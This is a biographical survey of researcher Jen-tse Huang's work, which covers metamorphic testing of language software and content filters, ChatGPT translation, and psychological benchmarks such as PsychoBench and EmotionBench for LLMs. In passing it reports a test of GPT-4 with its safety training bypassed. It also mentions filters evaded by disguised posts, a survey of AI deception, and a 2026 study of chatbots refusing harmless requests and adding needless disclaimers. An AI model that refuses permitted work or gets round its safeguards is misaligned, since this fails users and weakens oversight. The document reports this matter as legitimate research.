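# Jen-tse Huang: from software testing in Hong Kong to evaluating language models at Johns Hopkins

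## Education, posts and collaborators

Jen-tse Huang (黃任澤), also known as Jay, is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore who designs tests for artificial intelligence, mostly for large language models (LLMs). LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on text to predict what comes next. Huang began with software testing at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), then started giving chatbots the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Huang later tested whether a model can keep something in mind without writing it down. Huang also co-wrote an argument against metrics for AI welfare, the idea that things could go well or badly for an AI system in a way that matters morally.

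### Reliability and construct validity

An LLM computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbot developers train the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, so that it replies to a question instead of merely continuing it. The model usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Small changes in wording also shift the probabilities. Both effects make a chatbot's test scores harder to trust.

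A psychological scale is a standard questionnaire meant to measure a trait, an attitude or an emotion. Respondents read statements such as "I feel at ease among strangers" and mark their agreement from 1 to 5. The psychologist reverses the scores for statements with the opposite meaning, so that a 5 for "I avoid parties" counts as a 1 for sociability, and then averages the scores for each trait. The average is meaningful because psychologists have checked, on many human respondents, how it relates to what those people are like, but those checks don't automatically apply to a chatbot.

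Psychologists judge such a scale by its reliability and its construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. Construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. If a bathroom scale always reads 5 kg too high, a person who weighs 70 kg will see 75 kg every time. The scale is perfectly reliable but wrong. Reliability concerns only the random variation between weighings, so repeated weighing will not reveal the constant 5 kg error. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as a dumbbell of known weight.

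A bathroom scale that reads 5 too high still responds to weight, and its owner can subtract 5. A questionnaire can go wrong more thoroughly. Suppose a chatbot agrees with almost any statement. If most of the statements about sociability describe sociable people, the chatbot will score high on every run because of its habit of agreeing, and subtracting a constant won't correct the score. A score has to be fairly steady to measure a lasting trait well, but a steady score may still measure the wrong thing.

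### Degrees and posts

Huang received a BSc in computer science from Peking University in 2019 as a student of Yuanpei College, where students can choose any major and take courses from across the university. On a personal home page, Huang credits the college with an education in psychology, sociology, economics and philosophy as well as computing. Huang's later papers draw heavily on psychology.

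Huang then did a doctorate at CUHK under Michael R. Lyu, who studies software reliability, meaning whether a program keeps working without failure. Huang was a teaching assistant for discrete mathematics in 2020 and for software engineering in 2021 and 2022, and graduated in 2024. According to CUHK, the thesis is titled *Cognitive and Behavioral Human-Machine Alignment: From Individuals to Collectives*. By contrast, three other members of Lyu's group who graduated that year wrote theses with "reliability" in the title, on cloud systems, system logs and Python programs.

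Huang also interned at Tencent AI Lab, a research arm of the Chinese internet company. The only source for the exact dates is a career-aggregator site, but the connection goes back at least to 2022, when Huang co-wrote the paper on the system for translating African languages that Tencent entered in that year's Conference on Machine Translation.

Sources disagree on the dates of Huang's research visit to the University of Southern California. Lyu's group at CUHK lists it as July to December 2023, which are also the months of fellow student Wenxuan Wang's visit to UCLA. The aggregator lists July 2024. The later year seems more likely because Huang's visit appears above an internship that began in June 2024 on the group's list, which runs roughly from newest to oldest and was last edited in July 2024. A visit from July to December 2024 would also fit before Huang's start at Johns Hopkins, which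 the aggregator dates to February 2025. However, 2023 remains possible, and the February date also lacks a second source.

As of June 2026, Huang is a postdoctoral researcher with Mark Dredze at the Johns Hopkins Center for Language and Speech Processing. Dredze directs the university's Data Science and AI Institute. Huang also works closely with Maarten Sap of the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

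Huang's stated research interests changed considerably over these years. In 2023 they were the reliability, robustness and interpretability of deep learning models, particularly adversarial attack and defence. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. By 2025, Huang's conference profile described an interest in using social science to evaluate "single LLMs as individuals and multiple LLMs as a collective". Huang's stated aim on the home page is to make machines "more cognitively and behaviorally aligned with humans".

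The two later descriptions restate the title of the 2024 thesis in different words, so the change of direction came during the doctorate. AI safety researchers mostly use "aligned" for systems that do what their makers or users intend, whereas Huang's wording refers to machines that think and behave more like people. The description about evaluating fits the publication list better, because most of the papers measure how models behave and few try to change them.

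### Co-authors

Huang's closest collaborator is Wenxuan Wang, who later moved to Renmin University. Lyu's group at CUHK lists fifteen papers by Huang, and Wang and Lyu co-authored all of them. Huang is first author of six and Wang of another six. The papers Wang led include tests of software that screens online posts for abuse, and studies of social bias in image generators and of the safety of LLMs in different languages. Huang led the papers that gave chatbots psychological tests. Two of the remaining three papers are on adversarial attacks against image-recognition models, and their first author is Jianping Zhang, another of Lyu's students.

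Wenxiang Jiao and Zhaopeng Tu were collaborators from Tencent. Jiao co-wrote eight of the fifteen papers, and Tu co-wrote six of those eight. They wrote a journal article with Huang, Wang and Lyu on how multilingual translation systems learn shortcuts. They also co-wrote PsychoBench and EmotionBench, two collections of psychological tests for LLMs. Jiao worked without Tu on the study of whether such tests give chatbots stable scores.

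Man Ho Lam and Eric John Li were CUHK undergraduates. Huang lists them among thirteen mentored undergraduates and gives Lam's topic as multi-agent systems, in which several models work together or compete, and Li's as the evaluation of LLMs. Both students co-wrote the same four papers, all with Huang as first author: the two test collections, the study of stable scores, and a study in which models play games against one another. They therefore contributed to most of the work in the turn to psychology.

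The mentoring continued in the same way afterwards. Three younger students on the list, Jiaxu Zhou, Tailin Jin and Zixi Chen, are co-authors of a 2025 paper on how well a team of models performs when one of them makes mistakes. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Sap is last on this paper and Lyu second to last, while Lyu is last on every other paper in the CUHK list. A version of the paper came out in 2024 with "malicious" instead of "faulty" agents in its title, so the work with Sap probably began before the move to Baltimore.

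### Publications

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers judge full papers and the leading venues reject most of them. Huang has published in both software engineering and AI. Software engineers meet at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) and the Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE). The main general AI conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) covers language research, and Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) covers image research.

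| Year | Paper | Subject | Venue | Huang's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* | Attacks on image recognition | CVPR | 3rd of 7 (Jianping Zhang first) |
| 2022 | *AEON* | Checking the quality of test sentences | ISSTA | 1st of 6 |
| 2023 | *MTTM* | Testing filters for text | ICSE | 2nd of 8 (Wenxuan Wang first) |
| 2023 | *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* | Testing filters for images | ASE | 3rd of 7 (Wenxuan Wang first) |
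| 2024 | *On the Humanity of Conversational AI* | PsychoBench | ICLR | 1st of 9 |
| 2024 | *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* | Stability of questionnaire scores | EMNLP | 1st of 6 |
| 2024 | *Apathetic or Empathetic?* | EmotionBench | NeurIPS | 1st of 8 |
| 2025 | *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* | Models playing games | ICLR | 1st of 10 |
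| 2025 | *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* | Teams with a faulty member | ICML | 1st of 9 |

The organisers of ICLR 2024 chose the PsychoBench paper as one of 86 oral presentations out of 7,404 papers (1.16%), the most selective acceptance among his papers. The choice reflects the reviewers' opinion of the paper and does not show whether the questionnaires measure the same things in a chatbot as in a person.

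The nine papers are a small part of Huang's output. The bibliography site CSauthors lists at least 58 from 2022 to 2025, although some works appear twice, once as a preprint (a version posted before review) and once as a conference paper. Many of the 2025 preprints are on subjects far from psychology, such as virtual reality games, mathematical reasoning and bias in computer code written by LLMs. *The PIMMUR Principles*, another 2025 preprint, is closer to the distinction between reliability and validity, as it covers what makes experiments with whole societies of LLMs valid.

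dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, splits Huang's papers between two entries. The main one is under CUHK, and the other, *Jen-Tse Huang 0003*, is under Johns Hopkins. As of February 2026, the Johns Hopkins entry held two preprints from 2025. *FairGamer*, by Bingkang Shi, Huang, Guoyi Li, Xiaodan Zhang and Zhongjiang Yao, is about the biases of LLMs in video games. The other preprint is a survey of AI deception by Boyuan Chen and 58 co-authors, including Huang and Wenxuan Wang. A month earlier, the survey was still on dblp's *Jen-Tse Huang* page, which holds papers that the editors have not yet matched to a person. The editors have some reason to be careful, because researchers at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan and RWTH Aachen University in Germany have the same name.

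### Talks and service

The subjects of Huang's talks have changed along with those of the papers. In April 2024 Huang gave a talk titled "On the Humanity of Large Language Models" at Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A year later Huang presented "LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memories" at the National University of Singapore, and online to the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Huang gave that talk again in November 2025 as a keynote at the Widening NLP workshop, held alongside EMNLP in Suzhou.

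Huang reviews for conferences and journals, and in 2026 served as an area chair, overseeing the review of a group of submissions. In 2025 Huang helped organise a regional meeting of language researchers in New England and the first PersonaLLM workshop, held at NeurIPS, on LLMs that take on the character of a particular person.

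## Testing language software and content filters

Huang's early work at CUHK starts from the problem that nobody can write down the right answer for every sentence a language program may be given. A tester can check a calculator against known sums, but to check a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, someone first has to read and label each review, which is slow and expensive. Software engineers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

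### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing, introduced in 1998, compares a program's outputs with one another instead of with a known correct answer. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't change the output, runs the program on both versions and reports an error if the outputs differ. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) illustrates this with squaring. Since x² must equal (−x)², a program that gives different results for 7 and −7 has a bug, and the tester can find it without knowing what 7² is.

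Suppose a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, receives "The film was great" and returns "positive". The tester then replaces "film" with "movie". If the classifier now returns "negative", at least one of its answers is wrong, and the tester has found the fault without labelling either sentence. If it returns "negative" both times, it passes despite being wrong, because the test checks only consistency.

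Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4 and two other LLMs, using sentences that already had labels. In roughly 27% of the tests, the model passed although its answer to the original sentence was wrong. In another 11%, it failed although its answer to the original was right, so checking that answer against the label would have found no error.

### False alarms and AEON

Unlike the squaring rule, "change a word but keep the meaning" is not exact, and programs that make such changes automatically get it wrong in two ways. Sometimes they change the meaning, as when one program turned "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" into "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork". A classifier that switches from negative to positive is right, but the test counts the switch as an error. They also produce unnatural English. The same program changed a description of a relationship from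 "worthy of our respect" to "costly of our respect", which leaves even a human reader unsure of the label.

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how common these false alarms were and built a filter for them. They used four existing techniques to generate 8,000 test cases for three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The programs apparently failed 3,262 of these cases. The researchers sampled 500 of the failures and recruited 150 native English speakers with university degrees to judge them, with three judges for each question. The judges rated how similar the original and new versions were in meaning and how natural the new version sounded, and also did the task themselves.

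In 44% of the sampled failures, the judges' answer differed from the one the test expected, so the test was at fault. The changed text had lost the original meaning in 71% of the sampled failures and sounded unnatural in 57%, while 15% had neither problem. These percentages are of the reported errors, not of all 8,000 cases.

AEON gives each changed text two scores, one of which measures how similar its meaning is to the original's. To calculate this score, AEON uses a language model to turn every word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then compares the two versions over the whole text and over a patch of about five words around each change. The whole-text similarity makes up 70% of the score, the average patch similarity 20% and the lowest patch similarity 10%.

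The patches matter because two long sentences that differ in one word look almost identical overall, even if that word is "not". If the whole texts score 0.95 but the only changed patch scores 0.60, the result is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845. This is below the 0.87 cut-off for sentiment, so AEON discards the case. Context also helps, because "charged" and "indicted" are close in meaning in a courtroom but not in a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in.

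To score naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in gaps, to compute the hidden word's probability. The lowest probability makes up 60% of the score and the average makes up 40%, with a cut-off of 0.21. When one technique changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a film review, the sentence passed for naturalness with 0.22, but AEON filtered it out because it scored only 0.58 for meaning.

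Huang and colleagues compared these scores with the human ratings using average precision, which reaches 1 when a measure ranks every case of the wanted kind ahead of the rest. On meaning, AEON averaged about 0.69 over five datasets, 10% better than the best of ten earlier measures. On naturalness, it led by more than 15%, but the competition was weak, because the four other measures track which artificial neurons a test activates and are meant for judging whole test sets rather than grammar. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, one of these neuron measures beat AEON on meaning, 0.67 to 0.56.

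Filtering with AEON cut the share of reported errors that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. These figures don't include the real errors that the filter threw out. When the researchers added test cases to a film-review classifier's training data, cases that AEON ranked highly made the classifier more accurate and harder to fool than randomly chosen ones did.

Tests of LLMs still produce false alarms, as did tests of the older programs that Huang studied. Cho and colleagues checked 967 reported LLM failures by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, attributes the problem to the ambiguity of language.

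### Content filters for text and images

Content moderation software screens posts for abuse, malicious advertising and pornography. People disguise their posts to get past it, so a realistic test needs the disguises they use. Two studies led by Wenxuan Wang set out to collect them. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covered text, and *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) covered pictures that contain text.

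In each study, three annotators went through real posts in English and Chinese and picked out the harmful ones that someone had deliberately altered. The researchers turned each kind of alteration into a metamorphic rule, under which a product that flags the original post should also flag the altered one. The error rate is the share of altered posts that the product let through.

| | Text study | Image study |
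|---|---|---|
| Posts examined | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful and deliberately altered | 121 | 240 |
| Test rules | 11 | 21 |
| Commercial products | Google's Perspective, Baidu, Huawei | Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Highest error rate under any one rule | Google 83.9%, Baidu 52.2%, Huawei 82.5% | 100% for all five |
| Research model before retraining | 12.0–81.4% | 44–100% |
| Research model after retraining | 0–5.9% | 4–36% |

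The high figures are maximums, and most rules caused fewer errors. One of the eleven text rules caused no errors in any product. Among the other ten, Perspective's error rate on abusive language ranged from 19.4% to 83.9%. But the rates cover only posts that a product had caught in their original form. Huawei's product flagged 598 of 1,515 unaltered abusive messages, so its error rates understate how much abuse it missed.

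For images, the highest miss rates are an even weaker guide to everyday use. Seven of the 21 rules are each based on a single image. The most common alteration appeared in 46.3% of the altered images, and the products missed between 4% and 68% of the test images made with it, depending on the product and the type of content. The products detected an average of 97.8% of 150 harmful images from the internet that were not part of the altered test set.

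Both studies used human raters to guard against the false alarms that AEON had exposed. The altered texts averaged 4.51 out of 5 for still being harmful and 4.12 for being realistic, and the images averaged 4.46 and 4.05. Still, at least one image rule produces text that people also find hard to read until they edit the picture. A product that misses such an image fails to stop a message that isn't obvious to a human reader either.

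The researchers retrained a research model for text after adding 300 failed cases to its training data. Its error rates fell to almost zero, while its accuracy on ordinary posts fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. The image study used 1,000 failed cases. Both studies tested the retrained models using the same rules as the new training examples, so the results don't show how the models would handle a new kind of disguise. The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial products because the companies give customers only the verdicts, not access to the model.

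Huang's two papers with Jianping Zhang on adversarial attacks (2022 and 2023) are about transferability, which is whether a change designed to fool one image-recognition model also fools others.

### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

The products in Wang's studies date from 2023 or earlier, and the tests counted only harmful posts that got through, so a filter that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) also counted wrongly flagged posts, using more than five million queries sent to five commercial services in 2024. On one large set of reader comments, Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones. Google's Natural Language service missed only 1.8% but wrongly flagged 58.4%. On hate speech that avoids slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% but wrongly flagged only 1.2%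 of the harmless texts.

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) extended the metamorphic approach to audio. It applied 14 rules to harmful recordings and produced maximum error rates between 16.7% and 51.1% in five commercial products.

Developers now use LLMs as filters too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested guard models, which check the text going into or out of an LLM for safety, and found that their verdicts often flip when someone paraphrases the text. Training the models to give the same verdict on every paraphrase made them more consistent. Changing the instructions seems to affect verdicts less than changing the text. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two recent open models kept the same verdict on 95% and 96% of posts as the researchers made the moderation policy more detailed. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and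 *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that different LLMs often disagree markedly about the same content.

LLMs can also write the hate speech that filters have to catch. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors struggled with hate speech from newer LLMs. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) replicated the study with nine detectors and got broadly the same results. None of the detectors defended effectively against deliberate attacks. The replication used an LLM instead of people to label the new texts, which may have added some errors.

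Perspective API will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers won't be able to repeat the Perspective tests after that. Its scores have been widely used in research to measure how toxic online discussions and LLMs are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for measuring toxicity in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

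### Translation and the move to LLMs

During Wang's studies of other companies' filters, Huang was also working on translation at Tencent AI Lab. *Tencent's Multilingual Machine Translation System for WMT22 Large-Scale African Languages* (Jiao, Tu and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition entry for 24 African languages and 100 translation directions. Some language pairs had no example translations, so the team used its models to generate artificial ones. The team also adjusted the training so that languages with plenty of data wouldn't dominate, and trained separate models for groups of related target languages.

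The team measured quality mainly by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The entry came first on the automatic measures, averaging 14.09 against 13.28 for the runner-up. Translation between two African languages remained poor, at 8.04.

Much of the same team then tested ChatGPT as a translator, starting with the December 2022 version. In *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) used only 50 sentences from each test set because they could reach ChatGPT only through its web page. They asked ChatGPT for suitable prompts and tried three wordings on Chinese-to-English translation. The scores ranged from 23.25 to 24.73, a much smaller difference than the gap to Google Translate, which scored 31.66. ChatGPT came close to Google from German into English, scoring 43.71 against 45.04, but from English into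 Romanian it scored only 24.85 against 46.03.

ChatGPT also changed during the study. Its score on German-to-Chinese translation fell from 34.46 to 30.76 after an update in January 2023. Asking it to translate into English first and then into Chinese raised the score to 34.68. GPT-4, released that March, scored 38.16, close to Google's 38.71. The test used 50 sentences, too few for such a small difference to mean much.

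The AEON experiments had already shown another weakness of BLEU, which is that two sentences can share nearly all their words and still mean opposite things. Jiao and colleagues therefore also examined the Chinese-to-English translations by hand, and found the fewest errors in GPT-4's. *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (2025), from the company Yaraku, found ChatGPT competitive with two well-known systems for translation between Japanese and English, though it tested models from the same older generation. Automatic measures favoured GPT-3.5 over GPT-4, while human evaluators found GPT-3.5 more accurate and GPT-4 more fluent.

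## Giving psychological tests to chatbots

In 2023 Huang began giving questionnaires to language models. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so he faced the oracle problem again, as in software testing. Huang and several co-authors handled this by comparing a chatbot's answers with one another, much as metamorphic testing does, and with people's answers.

### From one statement to a score

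The Big Five Inventory is a questionnaire with 44 statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable". It gives scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. It is one of thirteen questionnaires in PsychoBench, which Huang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Who Is ChatGPT?* (2023). ICLR published the paper in 2024 as *On the Humanity of Conversational AI*.

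A program tells the model to reply only with numbers, here from 1 to 5. It then sends the meaning of each number and a list of statements in random order, and the model returns a number for each statement. The extraversion score is the average of eight answers, after reversing those for statements that describe a quiet person. The researchers ran each questionnaire ten times with the statements reshuffled and averaged the results. They set the models' randomness to zero or almost zero, so most of the variation between runs probably comes from the shuffling.

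GPT-4 averaged 3.5 for extraversion, against 3.2 in the human comparison group. The researchers counted a difference only if a statistical test estimated that chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The human scores come from earlier studies, with a different group for nearly every questionnaire. The Big Five scores came from 1,221 people aged 16 to 28 in three Chinese provinces, and those for a test of "dark" traits came from 470 psychology undergraduates in the United States. Huang and colleagues warn that these groups don't represent humanity as a whole.

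The numbers-only rule makes the answers easy to process and makes models less likely to refuse to discuss personal opinions. It also leaves a model no way to reply that a statement doesn't apply to it.

### How stable the scores are

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Big Five scores stay consistent when the prompt changes. (The EMNLP 2024 version has "On" instead of "Revisiting" in its title.) They used five versions of the instructions, five wordings of the statements, ten languages, five kinds of answer label (such as "A, B" or "1, 2") and two orders for the answer options, which combine to give 5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 2,500 settings. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

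GPT-3.5's scores had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 0.3 or 0.4 points on each trait, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. Only 77 of the 2,500 results (3%) fell far from the rest. Nearly all of these came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that labeled the answer options with numbers and listed them from strong agreement down to strong disagreement. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 understood the options less well in those languages.

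They also retested GPT-3.5 every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period in which OpenAI updated the model. No trait's average differed by more than 0.28 points between any two dates.

GPT-3.5's answers were clearly not random, but the comparison with people makes the model look too consistent. The human figure measures how much people differ from one another, while the GPT-3.5 figure measures how much one model's score moves when the prompt changes. A fairer comparison would be with one person retaking the test in another form. The differences between models are also small. In PsychoBench, the average extraversion scores of the five models ranged from 3.5 to 4.0, so a single result with a spread of 0.4 could easily put two models in the wrong order.

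Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's personality scores varied across three versions of the instructions. Huang and colleagues, who found the scores stable, attributed the disagreement to method, since they averaged the answers while Gupta's team took the most likely one.

GPT-3.5's scores also changed a lot when the researchers told it to portray a particular personality or a villain. Making it write a sad or happy story first had little effect, and playing a hero left the scores close to the default. The stable profile is therefore that of the model in its usual role as an assistant.

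### PsychoBench

The thirteen questionnaires fall into four groups. Three cover personality traits, including the dark traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Four cover relationships and social roles: gender roles, job interests, beliefs about culture, and attachment to romantic partners. Three cover motivation: confidence, optimism and love of money. The last three cover emotional abilities.

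Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Four of the results, with three of the models, were:

| Measure | Possible range | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 1–5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| "Lying" scale | 0–21 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 7.1 (men), 6.9 (women) |
| Confidence in handling problems | 10–40 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 30.4 | 29.6 |
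| Empathy | 1–7 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

The researchers conclude that the models are more confident than people and have notably higher emotional intelligence. But the questionnaires on emotional abilities ask respondents to rate themselves. GPT-4's score of 6.8 means that it agreed almost completely with statements describing an empathetic person, which doesn't show that it can notice when someone is upset.

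The "Lying" scale gives another reason for doubt. It consists of questions such as "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?", to which few people can honestly answer yes. Psychologists use it to spot respondents who make themselves look too good. If someone scored 18 out of 21, a psychologist would hesitate to trust their answers to the other questionnaires.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 with its safety training bypassed. Its personality scores moved closer to the human averages, and its empathy score fell to 4.6.

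### EmotionBench

PsychoBench measures a model once, whereas EmotionBench measures it before and after an imagined event. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, collected 428 situations from 18 psychology papers and sorted them into 36 types. The situations are meant to provoke anger, anxiety, depression, frustration, jealousy, guilt, fear or embarrassment. The paper's title at NeurIPS 2024 was *Apathetic or Empathetic?*

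The main measure is a list of twenty feelings, ten positive ("excited") and ten negative ("upset"). The respondent rates each from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative totals each run from 10 to 50. A model rates the feelings, is told to imagine being the main character in a situation, and then rates them again. The researchers also collected 1,266 responses online from people who followed the same steps with some of the situations.

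| | Positive score before | Change | Negative score before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.0 | −7.8 | 22.7 | +7.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.9 | −10.8 | 10.0 | +19.3 |

GPT-4 began with almost the highest possible positive score and the lowest possible negative one, so an unpleasant situation could only lower the first and raise the second. This partly explains its strong reaction. Afterwards, its positive score was about 22, close to the human score of 23, but its negative score was about 32, compared with 24 for people.

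The answers did depend on the situation. When the researchers made situations pleasant or neutral, for example by having the character keep a promise to their children instead of breaking it, GPT-3.5's positive score was 14.3 points higher and its negative score 10.4 points lower.

In one situation, the character buys something and then learns that an acquaintance paid far less for the same item. People's negative scores rose, while those of the GPT and Llama models fell. Huang and colleagues interpret the models' drop as pleasure at another person's good luck, but it could equally reflect the polite answers that chatbot training rewards.

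The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 eight other questionnaires, one for each emotion, that don't ask directly about current feelings. Only the depression score changed significantly after the situations. They took this as a failure to connect situations that arouse the same emotion. But the human participants filled in only the list of twenty feelings, so nobody knows whether their scores on the other eight would have changed. An argument with a classmate, for example, needn't change a person's answer to the anger questionnaire's statement about sometimes being unable to control the urge to hit someone.

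In a small test of behaviour, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to describe twenty demographic groups. It never refused when given no situation to imagine, but it refused 29.5% of the time after negative situations and 12.5% after positive ones. The researchers treated a refusal as a sign that the model's safeguards had detected toxic content. This is indirect evidence at best, since a model may also refuse because a sad story combined with a question about ethnicity looks suspicious.

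### From single models to groups

Games let researchers observe a model's choices, so they don't have to rely on what it writes about itself. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of a model play eight games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. ICLR published the paper in 2025 as *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*.

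In three of the games, players do best by coordinating. They guess two-thirds of the average number the group chooses, decide whether to visit a bar that may be overcrowded, or divide a sum of money. Three others reward selfishness. In these, players pay into a shared pot, split a restaurant bill or bid in a sealed auction. In the last two, players take turns to shoot at one another or to propose how pirates should share gold. The researchers ran each game five times and scored play from 0 to 100 by how close it came to a strategy they treated as optimal.

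The restaurant game, known as the Diner's Dilemma, shows what "optimal" means here. Ten diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs 10 and is worth 15 to the diner, while an expensive one costs 20 and is worth 20. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 in value but only 1 to the diner's share of the bill, so each diner gains 4. But if all ten switch, each ends up with 20 − 20 = 0 instead of 15 − 10 = 5. The scoring rewards the expensive dish, so a group that cooperates and leaves everyone better off scores near 0, as GPT-4 Turbo did with 0.9.

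Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average of the thirteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, at 69.8. GPT-4o followed with 66.7 and Llama 3.1 70B with 65.9, while the newest version of GPT-3.5 scored 44.4. The order at the top is uncertain because GPT-4o's overall score had a standard deviation of 4.7.

Wording mattered much more here than in the personality tests. Adding an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-3.5's score in the Diner's Dilemma by 78.5 points, as the model concluded that acting selfishly was to its advantage. GPT-3.5 also failed to adapt to some changes in the rules. It went to the bar about half the time whatever the bar's capacity, and kept paying into the shared pot even when the pot returned nothing.

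### Do the questionnaires measure personality?

A chatbot's questionnaire score can be steady for reasons that have little to do with personality. The Big Five statements are public, so they were probably in the model's training data, perhaps along with typical answers. Huang and colleagues reworded the statements to guard against memorised answers. But a chatbot may also have learned how a helpful assistant describes itself, and it could give answers that fit that description whatever the wording or language of the statements.

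Habits of answering are another possible cause. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) found several in *Large language model psychometrics*, their review of research on psychological tests for LLMs. Some models favour whichever option is labelled "A". Others agree with both a statement and its opposite. Many choose the socially desirable answer, which raises extraversion scores and lowers neuroticism scores.

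The last of these habits, picking the more admirable answer, fits Huang's results best. A model that always did this would get a high "Lying" score, as GPT-4 did. Reversing the order of the options works against a preference for one position, and the Big Five Inventory limits the effect of always agreeing by including statements that describe both ends of each trait. Neither precaution helps against a model that always picks the more admirable answer.

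Ye and colleagues describe the evidence on reliability as mixed, with better results for personality than for political opinions. They count Huang's study among the favourable ones. They have stronger doubts about validity, because human traits may not exist in models in the same form. In people, answers to the Big Five statements cluster into five fairly separate traits, but some studies of LLMs have not found this pattern. Ye and colleagues compare the problem to using a questionnaire from one culture in another without checking that its concepts apply there.

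Huang's papers differ on validity. In the reliability study, Huang and colleagues say that they have not established it and that a model might answer consistently yet behave inconsistently. For the PsychoBench paper, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play an ordinary person, a hero, a psychopath and a liar, and gave it both the questionnaires and questions that might draw unsafe answers. In the psychopath and liar roles, it scored higher on dark traits and gave more unsafe answers, which the researchers took as evidence of satisfactory validity.

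In that experiment, assigning a model a role changed its questionnaire scores. But the instruction to play a psychopath could have produced both the high scores and the unsafe answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores predict how a model behaves without an assigned role.

Reproducing the scores can't settle the matter either, because it shows only that they didn't result from a quirk in the original code. In *Shachi*, Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PsychoBench and EmotionBench as part of a set of ten tasks for simulating groups of AI agents. They report replicating earlier work with new versions of the agents from eight of the ten tasks.

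### Tests against behaviour in 2026

The more direct check is to compare a model's answers with what it does. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. If the answers still failed to match behaviour, the use of human traits could not be the reason. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

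The questionnaire was highly reliable, yet its scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The ratings were noisy, but Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, and with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. For caution, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14.

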